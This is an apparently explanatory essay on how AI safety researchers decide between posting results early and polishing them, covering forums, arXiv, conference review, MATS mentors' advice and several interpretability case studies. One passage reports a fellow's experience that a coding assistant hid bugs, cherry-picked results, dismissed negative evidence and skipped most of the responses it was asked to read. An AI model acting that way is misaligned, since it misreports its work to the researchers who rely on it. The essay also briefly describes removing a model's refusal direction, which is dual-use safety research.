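# Perfectionism versus shipping early in writing up AI safety research

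## What do shipping early and polishing mean in AI safety research?

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Like other scientists, they have to decide when a result is ready for other people to read, and the person deciding is often early in their career. For example, a research fellow in the last weeks of a three-month programme might have some results and a half-written draft. The fellow can post the draft now or work on it for two more months.

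Shipping early means making a write-up public once it can inform readers, before its author considers it finished, and revising it later. Polishing means any work the author does on a result before release. Some polishing is worth the delay. Polishing becomes perfectionism when the author holds the work back to meet a higher standard than its readers or purpose require.

"Polish" refers to at least four different kinds of work on a draft, though the word suggests a single quantity.

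### Four jobs inside polish

One job is to check that the result is true. The author looks for bugs in the code, reads the raw data, repeats the experiment with different random seeds, and looks for mundane explanations of a striking result. A separate job is to gather more evidence about how widely a true result holds. This might mean testing a second model, using a larger dataset, or running an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see whether the effect remains.

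Checking for mistakes and strengthening the case overlap in practice, since a good control experiment can do both. They are still worth separating, because an author who has tried only one model can say so in a sentence and let readers adjust, whereas a bug the author never looked for goes unreported.

Most people probably take "polish" to mean making the writing clear by putting the main claim at the top, labelling the axes, and cutting paragraphs that only made sense to the author. This saves readers time without changing the research result.

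Polishing also includes fitting the work to a venue, the conference or journal that might publish it. ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to submit an abstract some days before the full paper, allows no new authors after the abstract deadline, and makes authors hide their names from reviewers. Meeting these requirements doesn't help a reader understand the result, but preparing for a venue can lead authors to do other kinds of polishing too, such as adding an experiment because they expect a reviewer to ask for it.

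Suppose the fellow has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is giving a deliberately false answer. On 200 test questions, half of them with false answers, the probe is right 188 times, or 94%. The draft reads well and has good figures. But the fellow never checked whether the probe's training data contains reworded versions of the test questions. Suppose it does for 150 of them. The probe could have got all 150 right from memory, in which case it got only 38 of the 50 new questions right, or 76%, where guessing would give about 50%. That would still be a finding, but a much weaker one than the 94% reported in the draft.

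A mentor thinking about the prose will tell this fellow to stop polishing and post, while a colleague thinking about the test questions will say the draft needs more work. They seem to disagree about perfectionism, but they would probably agree quickly if each said which part of the work they meant.

If the fellow instead removes the duplicates and reports the 76% in a page of bullet points with one ugly plot, the result is much better checked but poorly written, and the evidence still comes from a single model. Finding the duplicates might take an afternoon, running three more models a fortnight, and preparing a conference version the rest of the two months. "Post now or wait two months" is therefore a misleading way to put the choice, because the fellow could do the afternoon's work and skip the rest.

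### Where results appear

How much of each job a draft needs depends partly on where it will be published. AI safety researchers can publish in an unusually wide range of places, with waiting times from seconds to most of a year.

The quickest way to ship early is to post a short note on a forum. LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better, has hosted a great deal of AI safety discussion. In 2019 it made short notes an official feature called "shortform". (The EA Forum, the main forum of the effective altruism movement, has the same feature under the name "quick takes".) *Shortform Beta Launch* (Raemon, 2019) defined shortform as writing that is short or took little time, including brainstorming. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, had noticed that the blank page of a full post made it seem necessary to write a three-page essay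 when the idea needed three paragraphs. The new format would let people click "submit" without worrying whether their writing was good enough.

A shortform note is a comment on the author's own page, so it appears at once, usually without anyone checking it first. Its readers are mainly people who already follow the author's thinking. Raemon wanted the notes to be easier to find, but saw being "a bit less visible" as part of the point. Some notes later grow into full posts. Others are more like questions to colleagues. In March, for example, Daniel Tan (2026) posted a quick note on LessWrong listing ways in which research on model personas, the characters a language model can take on, might help with alignment, and asked readers how useful they thought each one was.

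Full forum posts are nearly as fast. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators review a new user's first post or comment before it goes live, monitor the next few, and set a higher bar for writing about AI. Established users publish immediately. Readers judge posts after publication, through comments and through votes, which add up to a score called karma.

According to Ruby's *LessWrong FAQ*, the front page favours posts that are recent and have high karma, so a post that readers like stays near the top for longer. The moderators also pick about three posts a week to send to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them open the email. Most posts are not picked, and an author cannot know in advance whether a LessWrong post will reach a handful of people or many thousands.

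The LessWrong team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. It is more selective than LessWrong, and everything on it also appears there. It is intended for researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profits who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, published in 2021 and still on the site, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review. Anyone else can submit a post and get a decision within three days, and people can read and discuss the post on LessWrong in the meantime. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Forum without the author asking.

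The team holds the Forum to a higher standard than LessWrong but does not require a finished paper. Its rule of thumb in *Welcome & FAQ!* is that a thought you would raise with a colleague in your lab, or at a research workshop, is welcome. The fellow's page of bullet points about the probe could qualify.

arXiv, a free online repository of scientific papers, is the next fastest option. Most papers there are preprints, which authors make public before or without peer review. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of preprinting in computing, reports that such repositories screen only for basic problems, such as plagiarism or offensive content, and usually post a paper within a few days. According to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday normally goes public at 20:00 that day, while one submitted late on a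 Friday afternoon waits until Monday evening. Moderators may hold a paper for longer, and The Decoder reported that arXiv now requires proof of peer review before it accepts review articles or position papers in computer science.

A preprint can reach academics who never read LessWrong. Posting one to arXiv is quick, but it is often a poor example of shipping early because a preprint has to look like a paper. Zhou and colleagues interviewed fifteen people working in AI and human-computer interaction and found that authors were moving from posting after a conference had accepted their paper to posting after they had submitted it. Even then, the preprint comes near the end of a project, once the authors have a version they would show to reviewers. The study also cites an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, so most authors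 seem to post there on the way to publishing at a conference.

None of the routes described so far requires anyone outside the project to test whether the result is true before it becomes public. Forum moderators judge whether a post suits the site, and arXiv's screening is not a review of the science. If the fellow's probe has memorised its test questions and the fellow doesn't notice before publishing, the error is left for readers to find.

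Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper and decide whether a conference or journal accepts it, is the slowest of these routes and the only one that includes outside assessment. In machine learning it happens mostly at conferences, on fixed dates. NeurIPS, one of the largest, took papers until 6 May 2026, released reviews on 22 July, gave authors a week from 27 July to discuss them with the reviewers, and announced decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. The conference itself is in December. ICLR is faster. Its call for papers set a deadline of 25 September 2026 and scheduled final decisions for 16 December, about twelve weeks later.

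Those figures don't include the wait for the next deadline. An author who finished a paper in mid-May 2026 had just missed the NeurIPS deadline and, on ICLR's calendar, would hear back seven months after finishing. Submitting to a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, avoids some of this wait. The suggested submission date for the 2026 NeurIPS workshops was 29 August, and organisers had to reply by 29 September.

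Conference papers go to machine learning researchers, most of whom do not work on safety. ICLR's list of nearly twenty subject areas mentions safety once, alongside fairness and privacy. The organisers also want finished work. They tell first-time authors who are not completely certain that everything in a paper is correct to "please keep working rather than submitting now", and remind them that rejected papers stay public with the authors' names attached. They write that they most want "your slow science" from experienced authors.

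Readers can see a paper before reviewers decide whether to accept it. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post the same paper on arXiv. This weakens anonymity somewhat. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey at two leading computer science conferences in which over a third of reviewers admitted to searching online for papers they were reviewing. Still, an author can share a result in a forum post in March, then post the paper on arXiv and submit it to a conference in the same week in May.

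### MATS and its mentors

The fellow in the example could be at MATS, short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with established ones as mentors. The main programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. MATS staff called research managers also meet most fellows weekly, track their progress and help when a project gets stuck. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of applicants got in.

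The latest cohort of the main MATS programme ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, half the time NeurIPS took this year from deadline to decision. Much of the formal writing therefore happens later. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the Anthropic mentors write that their fellows frequently receive funding and mentorship after the programme to complete the project, which usually results in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A fellow who wants something public before the main programme ends will usually publish a forum post or a preprint.

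Neither the research plan nor the symposium poster is a full public write-up, so fellows and their mentors have considerable freedom to decide when to publish. Some mentors urge fellows to post early because a draft has no effect if nobody sees it, but this is their personal advice. MATS has many research streams, each with its own mentors and working habits, so one mentor's rule of thumb is weak evidence of what the others think.

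## Why do some mentors advise posting before the work feels finished?

Two MATS mentors, Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, have published the advice they give to new researchers. Nanda wrote his while running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside language models. Perez, then at Anthropic, wrote his for people who run experiments on language models. Both want new researchers to move faster, but Nanda is more relaxed about what a finished write-up looks like.

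Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, wrote that it doesn't really matter whether a result comes out as a blog post, an arXiv paper or a peer-reviewed paper. The write-up "doesn't need to be polished", but it has to clearly present evidence strong enough to inform someone's opinion. A fellow who followed this advice could skip formatting for a venue and much of the work on the prose, but would still have to check the results. Nanda also thinks that researchers who aim for a conference from the start can end up choosing questions because they look good, or collecting whatever evidence reviewers like.

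The argument for posting early is roughly that research changes nothing until other people read it and use it. Writing it up also shows the author what is missing, comments help most while the project can still change, and every month of waiting has a downside. All of this is plausible, but some of it supports writing early or showing drafts to colleagues, neither of which requires a public post.

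### Testing the argument

Research generally needs readers. A safety team at an AI company may act on an internal memo, but a fellow outside the companies mostly depends on publishing. Nanda adds that authors who don't communicate their work well also miss out on recognition and career prospects. These are reasons to publish at some point, but not specifically in June, since a paper posted in August finds readers too. A post that people give up on in the second paragraph does little more than an unpublished draft would, so even an author in a hurry should probably spend an hour on the summary.

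Writing seems to expose gaps. Nanda says that people often notice missing experiments when they write, and that some only understand their project once they have written it up. He usually tells his fellows to start writing a month before a conference deadline. Perez (2024), in *Tips for empirical alignment research*, allows two to four weeks or more for an arXiv paper, and longer for a first one. He says this is partly because of the writing itself and partly because authors who thought they had their main results find that they need more experiments to make the point clearly. The fellow with the lie-detecting probe, for instance, would have to explain where the test questions came from, and might then open the file and see the duplicates.

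A private document would have the same effect, though. If a first draft usually reveals a missing experiment, an author who posts it the day it is finished will often post an incomplete result. This part of the argument favours starting to write early and leaving some time before posting.

A reader who spots the duplicated questions in week eight saves the fellow from building a whole paper on a false number, but forum posts may not attract that kind of reader. A staff member at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which was thinking of pushing its research fellows to post on LessWrong or X, asked LessWrong users about their experience. The staff member's own posts had led three interpretability start-ups to get in touch. The staff member had also contacted more than ten other authors after reading their posts, which led to two collaborations. But the staff member's posts had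 never brought great feedback on the research itself, and most of the good ideas had come from conversations of half an hour or more.

Someone who replied had a similar experience on LessWrong. Readers asked questions and described how they had used the research but gave no technical advice, though a collaborator's post on X did bring some. These are only two people's recollections, but they suggest that posting is better for meeting other researchers than for getting work corrected.

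Perez's fellows get much of their feedback without publishing anything. He asks them to post a progress update on Slack after each full day of work and to bring slides of their results to a weekly meeting. He warns that leaving out one or two details of how an experiment was run can make its results impossible to interpret. Forum readers have even less context, so a rough post can have ugly plots but still needs a full account of the method. Posting early is probably worth more to an independent researcher, who may have nobody else to ask, than to a fellow who sees a mentor every week.

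Perez thinks many junior researchers worry too much that someone else will publish first if they delay. In his experience, they overestimate how similar other people's work is to their own and are "almost never actually scooped". When it does happen, they can compare the two sets of results and build on both. One reason he gave, in February 2024, was that very few people were working on the same alignment problems, so this reassurance may weaken as the field grows.

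Polishing a draft also takes time the author could have used for other work, and that loss is harder to see. In *Mini Blog Post 27*, Nanda blames his perfectionism on loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. He notices the flaws in a draft and feels awful releasing it, but he doesn't see the work he isn't doing while he fixes them. His remedy is to think of the lost time as something concrete, such as another post he could have written.

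### Nanda's month of daily posts

Nanda came to this view by experiment. Some years before he led a research team, he set out to publish a blog post every day for a month, partly to become less of a perfectionist. He planned to publish only rough first drafts and to spend 15 minutes a day on them. By the end he was spending two or three hours a day and had written about 67,000 words.

He had one earlier post to compare the daily posts with. He had asked about ten people for comments on it and redrafted it repeatedly, and its 5,000 words had taken some 20 hours, or about four words a minute. The daily posts averaged 28 words a minute, a speed at which the earlier post would have taken three hours. Readers liked the rough posts at least as much, so he concluded that much of his polishing had been unnecessary. He still spent at least twice as long on getting introductions right, which he called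 "perfectionism done right".

This is decent evidence about one person's prose, but weaker evidence about research. The posts were mostly life advice, on subjects such as friendship, teaching and motivation, and had no experiments to check. Nanda reasoned that a mediocre post does little harm because people forget it, while a good one can reach many readers. But a research post with a bug can do more harm if other people build on it. He also wrote that he was still a perfectionist and found the lessons harder to apply outside blogging.

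Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in his introduction that the daily posts helped seed the field of mechanistic interpretability. In the interview, Nanda claimed only that the challenge had helped him produce the public work that later helped build the field. His account fits the retrospective better, because the habit of publishing seems to be what he carried into research.

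### An interim report and the paper that followed

The best-documented research case began in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Neural networks seem to represent more features, roughly the things they can detect, than they have neurons. They spread each feature over many neurons, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that might separate the features again. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and is trained to rebuild each snapshot of the larger network's activity from only a few of them.

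The researchers first tested the idea on synthetic data. They chose the features themselves, mixed them to make artificial neural activity, and were slightly surprised to find that the autoencoder could recover the originals. They then tried a small language model, but the results looked so different from the synthetic ones that they couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

They posted anyway because they wanted early comments and wanted other researchers to know that such a simple method worked on the invented data. They described the results as preliminary and incomplete, and left out the code to save time.

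The report contained a mistake. The autoencoder learns by minimising a loss, which was in effect:

loss = reconstruction error + α × (total size of the coefficients) / n

The coefficients measure how strongly the autoencoder uses each direction, so the penalty pushes it to use few of them. α sets the penalty's strength, and n is the number of directions in the dictionary. In a later comment on the post, Sharkey called dividing by n "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary's size halves the pressure on each coefficient, so the right value of α changes with the size. The report had listed a link between these two settings as a complication, and the division probably explains some of it. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith found the problem while working on the follow-up paper.

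The CBAI staff member also co-authored that paper, and joined the project after sending a message about the work to Sharkey, whom they already knew slightly. So posting early helped bring in a collaborator, and the error was found during the follow-up work.

In April 2023 the project published slides titled *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. They used a much smaller language model, and the plots looked a good deal more like those from the invented data. In the comments, a member of the project called the interim report's way of combining two measurements "pretty cursed". By June, outside researchers had repeated the experiments on invented data and shared their code in *[Replication] Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* (2023). Conjecture had left out its own code, which was proprietary. This saved its researchers some work but made it harder for readers to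 repeat the experiments.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a preprint from a project that Sharkey supervised, appeared nine months after the interim report. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published the peer-reviewed version at ICLR. The evidence now came from real language models. The team scored how interpretable the features were, pinpointed the features a model used for a task more precisely than other methods could, and found that a few features they studied closely had predictable effects on the model's output.

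Sharkey was reasonably happy with the decision to post early. He guessed that it had brought this line of research forward by between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months, and he noted that Anthropic had used the same method, or something close to it, in a parallel paper. According to the interim report, other people were already working on the problem, so the method might have appeared soon anyway.

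The report offered "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small language model held over 100,000 features, and said the team was not at all confident in the estimate. Sharkey had the impression that many people still read too much into it, and regretted not leaving out either the number or the language model results altogether. The finding on invented data held up when others repeated it. The team could have posted that part in December and kept the rest back until they understood it.

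### Later forum posts by interpretability researchers

The refusal-direction work, a MATS project that Nanda supervised, also appeared as a forum post before it became a paper. The team found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity, and that the model mostly stopped refusing when they removed that direction. The post went up in April 2024, and the paper followed in June with results from 13 open models. But the team had presented the post as a preview of a forthcoming paper, so this example is only weak evidence for releasing half-finished work.

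Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the forum differently that April, to publish a set of short pieces on sparse autoencoders that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". In one of them, the team reported that a single feature for anger steered a model's writing better than an existing method, while a similar attempt with weddings gave mixed results. A conference might well have rejected those findings, but they could help another researcher about to try the same thing.

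In March 2025 the team went further and posted negative results. It had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users write, and found that ordinary probes did better. The team said it would put less work into sparse autoencoders. Many groups were working on them by then, so every month of delay could have wasted other people's time as well as the team's.

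A month later, in *My research process* (2025), Nanda wrote that he had received only positive feedback for publishing negative results, which he credited to the healthy culture of mechanistic interpretability. He was well known by then, so a first-time author might get a cooler response, or none. In the same post, he warned that people who try to move fast can get sloppy and introduce bugs that slow them down later.

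### A project that ran on too long

One software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022 had the opposite experience. In 2023 the developer joined a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme where small teams do research together, and worked on it for 453 hours over 10 to 12 months. The team presented at the end of the camp, then continued for several more months until a NeurIPS workshop accepted its paper.

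By many standards that was a success, but the developer later listed it as a mistake. The extra months hadn't made the results any better, and the team should have published what it had when the camp ended. The developer now advises people to start with projects of one or two months and to publish several acceptable reports, each answering a specific question.

This is a very clear case of regretted delay, but the 453 hours include the camp itself, so they overstate the time lost to the delay. The developer also thought the project had been too ambitious for a beginner. Publishing sooner would have limited the damage but wouldn't have made the project better.

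### How many fellows publish, and who uses unreviewed work

MATS surveyed and interviewed fellows from the extension that ran from April to July 2024. They generally felt that they had built momentum in the main programme but finished it far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced work that outsiders could follow.

Of the 36 fellows in that extension, 75% published something, whether a paper, a forum post or a codebase. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes it in one place as a share of the whole cohort and in another as a share of those who published, which would be about 43% of the cohort. Only 16 fellows answered one of the surveys and 18 the other. The figures are more than two years old, and they don't show whether fellows who posted early did better than those who waited.

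Broader evidence suggests that people use research before it has been peer-reviewed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked at 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to US federal agencies. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). The study counted an article as a preprint if it was one on the day of the comment, even if it later passed peer review.

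Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 had since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. If researchers had waited for acceptance before posting those 401, the commenters couldn't have cited them when they did. This is a real benefit of not waiting for peer review, but the study doesn't show how polished the preprints were when posted. A citation in a comment also doesn't mean that an agency changed its mind. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

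### The posts nobody retells

Most of these cases are well known because they went well. The interim report led to an ICLR paper and the refusal post to a widely read one. People have much less reason to write about a rough post that got four votes and no comments. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, and that it helped to have joined a tiny field just before it grew. Someone who copies his publishing habits now won't have that advantage.

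Daily writing challenges give some idea of what the missing cases look like, because participants publish everything, including the duds. At Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley, participants must publish a post every day or go home, according to *On publishing every day for 30 days*. *November retrospective* describes trying the same thing from home while working most of the month. It calls most of the resulting posts "pretty mediocre", though plausibly still worthwhile. About a third had been sitting in a drafts folder for a long time.

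## How much work does a result need before it goes public?

Nanda tells new researchers to move fast, but he also estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper when he sees a boring explanation for its results that nobody tested. His estimate is one reader's impression, but it is a reason for caution about posting early, since a researcher in a hurry is likely to skip testing such explanations.

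### What Nanda wants authors to check

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda tells authors to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least three-quarters of them, before they start writing. When he can, he rebuilds a key experiment from scratch or looks for the same evidence with a different method. He also suggests that authors assume they have made a mistake and look for it.

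For exploratory work, in which a researcher tries many ideas and reports what turns up, he distrusts any result with a p-value above 0.001. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance alone. The fellow's lie-detecting probe passes this test. A probe that only guessed would get 38 or more of the 50 new questions right about once in 6,500 tries, a p-value of about 0.00015. But the draft's misleading 94% would have passed far more easily, because a p-value helps with noise but doesn't reveal duplicates, which somebody has to find by reading the data.

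Nanda also wants strong baselines, meaning the rival methods that a new method has to beat. A probe that is right 76% of the time looks less useful if asking the language model whether its last answer was true works better. He thinks authors naturally put more effort into their own method than into the baselines, which makes the comparison unfair. He also wants them to state their work's limitations, because they know about problems that readers could miss.

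This is all consistent with his view that a write-up "doesn't need to be polished". The guide has looser standards for appendices, and leaves fitting the paper to reviewers' tastes until the end of the project. If those changes make the paper worse, the authors can undo them before uploading to arXiv.

But he is stricter about a paper's prose than that phrase suggests. He recommends, only half joking, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined. The month he allows before a conference deadline includes time for writing, getting feedback, and looking for weaknesses. He admits he doesn't follow all this advice himself, especially in blog posts.

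Coding assistants have made experiments faster to run, so checking the results matters more. One participant in the MATS programme of January to March 2026 used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all their coding. It wrote working code very quickly, but it also hid bugs, cherry-picked results and dismissed negative evidence as noise. When the participant asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude often named a file after the behaviour it was supposed to conceal. When asked to read 150 responses, it often read fewer than 10% of them.

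The participant once ran four serious experiments at once, and all four had critical logical flaws. After that, the participant ran no more than two at a time. This is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since improved on, and the participant expected the details to become outdated quickly. The limit on human attention will probably last longer. If the fellow asked an assistant whether the probe's training data contained any test questions, and it searched only for exact matches, it would miss the duplicates because they were reworded.

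### Manheim and Byrnes on academic review

One way to make authors check their work is to have them write for reviewers who might reject it. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, an AI professor, urged AI safety researchers outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. He had heard several excuses from them for not doing so, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. David Manheim and Steven Byrnes, two researchers who write for the forums, argued in the comments about whether he was right.

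Byrnes began by noting that getting a paper into a conference takes a lot of time. He saw no reason to think that almost everyone was misjudging whether it was worth the time. He had worked full-time on alignment for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, and thought the decision was clear.

If the goal is to make AI safe, Manheim argued, authors should ask what the field gains from a publication, not just weigh the benefits and burdens to themselves. Most of the benefit goes to other people while the author bears the burden, so authors who consider only themselves will publish too little.

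Byrnes replied that the incentives mostly push the other way. Grants, jobs and status go to people who show visible signs of progress, and academics already chase fashionable topics or split one result into several papers for that reason. He agreed that somebody should explain safety research to machine learning researchers, but thought people in computer science departments were doing this all the time. He guessed that, for some people and projects, aiming for a conference would cut the research they did and shared with colleagues by a factor of two or more, and possibly by much more if it changed what they chose to work on.

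Manheim accepted that people put too much effort into signs of progress. But he thought people could very easily believe they were making real progress on work that reviewers would quickly show was half thought out or already done by someone else. Writing for review forced him to think more clearly. He also worried that people who never wrote papers for review wouldn't learn how, and so couldn't move to academic venues later.

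They also disagreed about how to reach experts. Byrnes writes posts for neuroscientists in their own vocabulary and emails them for comments before publishing. He was confident that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal papers. Some researchers he contacted told him he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to have read their peer-reviewed paper in detail. Someone in the thread replied that Byrnes is unusually proactive and has a PhD, and that a beginner with neither advantage may struggle to be taken seriously without publications.

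Manheim and Byrnes nearly agreed on preprints. Manheim "unambiguously" endorsed starting with arXiv, which he said gives authors many of the benefits without the burdens of review, though with less feedback. Authors can also submit the same paper to a journal and decide whether to finish the process after seeing the reviews. Byrnes thought an arXiv paper was a great choice in some cases. Preprints still take work, and Manheim had to rewrite and expand two earlier projects considerably to turn them into preprints.

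Neither Byrnes nor Manheim had data. Byrnes's factor of two is a guess about some projects, and he was arguing partly from his own success at getting experts to read his work. Manheim's advice seems better for a fellow with no publications and no habit of writing to strangers, at least for the first paper, though reviewers may still miss its mistakes.

### How often do reviewers agree?

In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured how consistent their reviewers were by copying a random 10% of submissions and giving the two copies of each to separate committees, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the results for the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

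The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on:

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

The real committees did only somewhat better than that. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, so rerunning the NeurIPS process would have replaced about half the accepted papers.

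Many of these papers were borderline. If one committee marked its decision as one that could go either way and the other committee decided differently, it seems fair to count that as agreement, which lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. In some of the remaining cases, only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered each to have a fatal flaw. Reviewers do catch real errors, but an author can't rely on being assigned a reviewer who will.

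Nanda cites this experiment as evidence that peer review is terrible at finding the truth, which is a slightly stronger claim than the results support. Two committees can agree and both be wrong, or disagree about whether a correct result is interesting. The experiment also has little bearing on Manheim's main argument, because an author who thinks harder while preparing for review benefits whatever the committee decides.

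### A peer-reviewed explanation that others revised

One of Nanda's own papers shows how a carefully checked result can still be wrong. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small neural networks that had learned to combine reorderings. Each network receives two reorderings, *a* and *b*, of five objects and has to name the single reordering with the same effect as doing both.

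The team concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = trace of ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)

Here ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, so this method would work. The team offered four lines of evidence that the network used it. For example, deleting the parts that should be essential under the theory destroyed the network's performance, while deleting the parts that should be noise did no harm. Nanda had come up with the algorithm before the key results arrived, and recalls feeling very confident. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper.

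Ten months after that preprint, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiment and found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case. The neurons instead seemed to sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that send object 1 to position 5. Most of the earlier evidence fitted this explanation equally well.

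The researchers looked for tests that would separate the coset explanation from the matrix explanation. Each neuron in the network normally outputs zero for a negative input. When the researchers made the neurons output the matching positive number instead, the network still got every answer right, and its error score fell. Only the coset explanation predicts this strange result.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later found structure that both papers had overlooked, and proposed an explanation that partly unites the earlier two. They used it to prove that 45% of the networks they trained on five objects were right at least 95% of the time. The earlier explanations alone gave them no useful guarantee. The history is therefore a little more complicated than a right theory replacing a wrong one.

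Another month spent on the first paper's prose would not have changed this. A better experiment might have, if somebody had thought of it, and Nanda now advises authors in his guide to choose experiments whose results differ depending on which explanation is true. But the correction came from outsiders, who could make it because the original team had published its code and described its setup in detail. Stander and colleagues also thank Nanda for telling them not to "hold back for fear of offending" him. An author who wants an early post to get this kind of scrutiny should probably spend a spare afternoon on the code rather than the prose.

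### Carlini's unreasonable effort

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for attacks on machine learning systems, polishes his papers far more than Nanda's blog posts suggest is necessary. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) advises putting "an unreasonable amount of effort" into experiments. He has several times worked for hours just to strengthen a "sometimes" in a paper to a "usually". He wants authors to run experiments in advance to answer questions a sceptical reader might ask about the setup. He calls the result the "maximal" version of the paper, with no obvious improvements left to make.

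He can do this because he drops most of his projects. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and begins each by quickly prototyping the part most likely to fail. If a project works but won't make a good paper, he suggests abandoning it, or perhaps turning it into a workshop paper or a blog post. He rewrites some abstracts four or five times, but thinks readers will forgive the occasional spelling mistake and that time spent proofreading could go to something more important.

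Carlini warns that in a young field, an author rushing to publish may make an arbitrary choice, knowing it is poorly justified, and everyone else may then copy it for years. But he also thinks a high-quality paper can have much more influence if it appears six months earlier, before people settle on how to do things. Both points apply to AI safety, where many methods are new. Researchers who post early and label their arbitrary choices as arbitrary might get some of the benefit with less of the harm.

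He gives this advice as someone with several awards and many papers, and he attributes a lot of his success to luck. A fellow with ten weeks can't start five projects to finish one, but can still follow the same order of work, testing the riskiest part first and polishing only if the idea survives.

### Reputation

Authors often delay because they fear looking foolish, and some of that fear is reasonable. One commenter on *Publish or perish* had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't tell what the article meant. These readers were judging the venue and the writing before they got to the evidence, so better checks alone wouldn't have persuaded them.

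Readers inside the field seem to care more about overclaiming. Nanda starts by assuming that a bold claim is false and looks for a flaw. If he finds one that the authors didn't check for, he generally moves on, but he thinks well of a paper that has already addressed it. For a new researcher who wants to impress readers like him, a plain post with an honest list of limitations is probably safer than a polished post without one.

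Careless work can also hurt people who had nothing to do with it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) describes how the field built its own channels for training, funding and publishing, and lost some outside scrutiny and trust as a result. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. Another group of academics warned that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, might repeat the errors of the ape language studies of 50 years ago, because a small community already worried about rogue AI might read too much into its own results.

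In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defends publishing quickly. He says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Transformer accepts that academic review is slow and often bad, especially now that some reviewers use ChatGPT to do it. Its complaint is mainly about who gets to see and criticise the work. A fellow could partly address that without waiting for a conference, by searching the older literature for a day and sending the draft to one researcher outside AI safety.

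### Writing quickly, and not publishing at all

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a method for writing quickly without overstating the case. The author reports how they came to believe something instead of building a full argument for it afterwards. The fellow might write that the probe scored 76% on 50 new questions, that it has been tested on only one model, and that the hunch about larger models comes from a conversation over lunch. Readers can then see how little evidence supports the hunch. This saves a lot of work on evidence and citations, but the author still has to check the result first.

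All of this assumes that a true result is safe to share. Tamsin Leake, who also works on alignment, objects that some alignment results shouldn't be published at all, because nobody can undo the release. An author can correct a wrong number in an afternoon, but editing a post won't make readers forget something that helps them build more dangerous systems.

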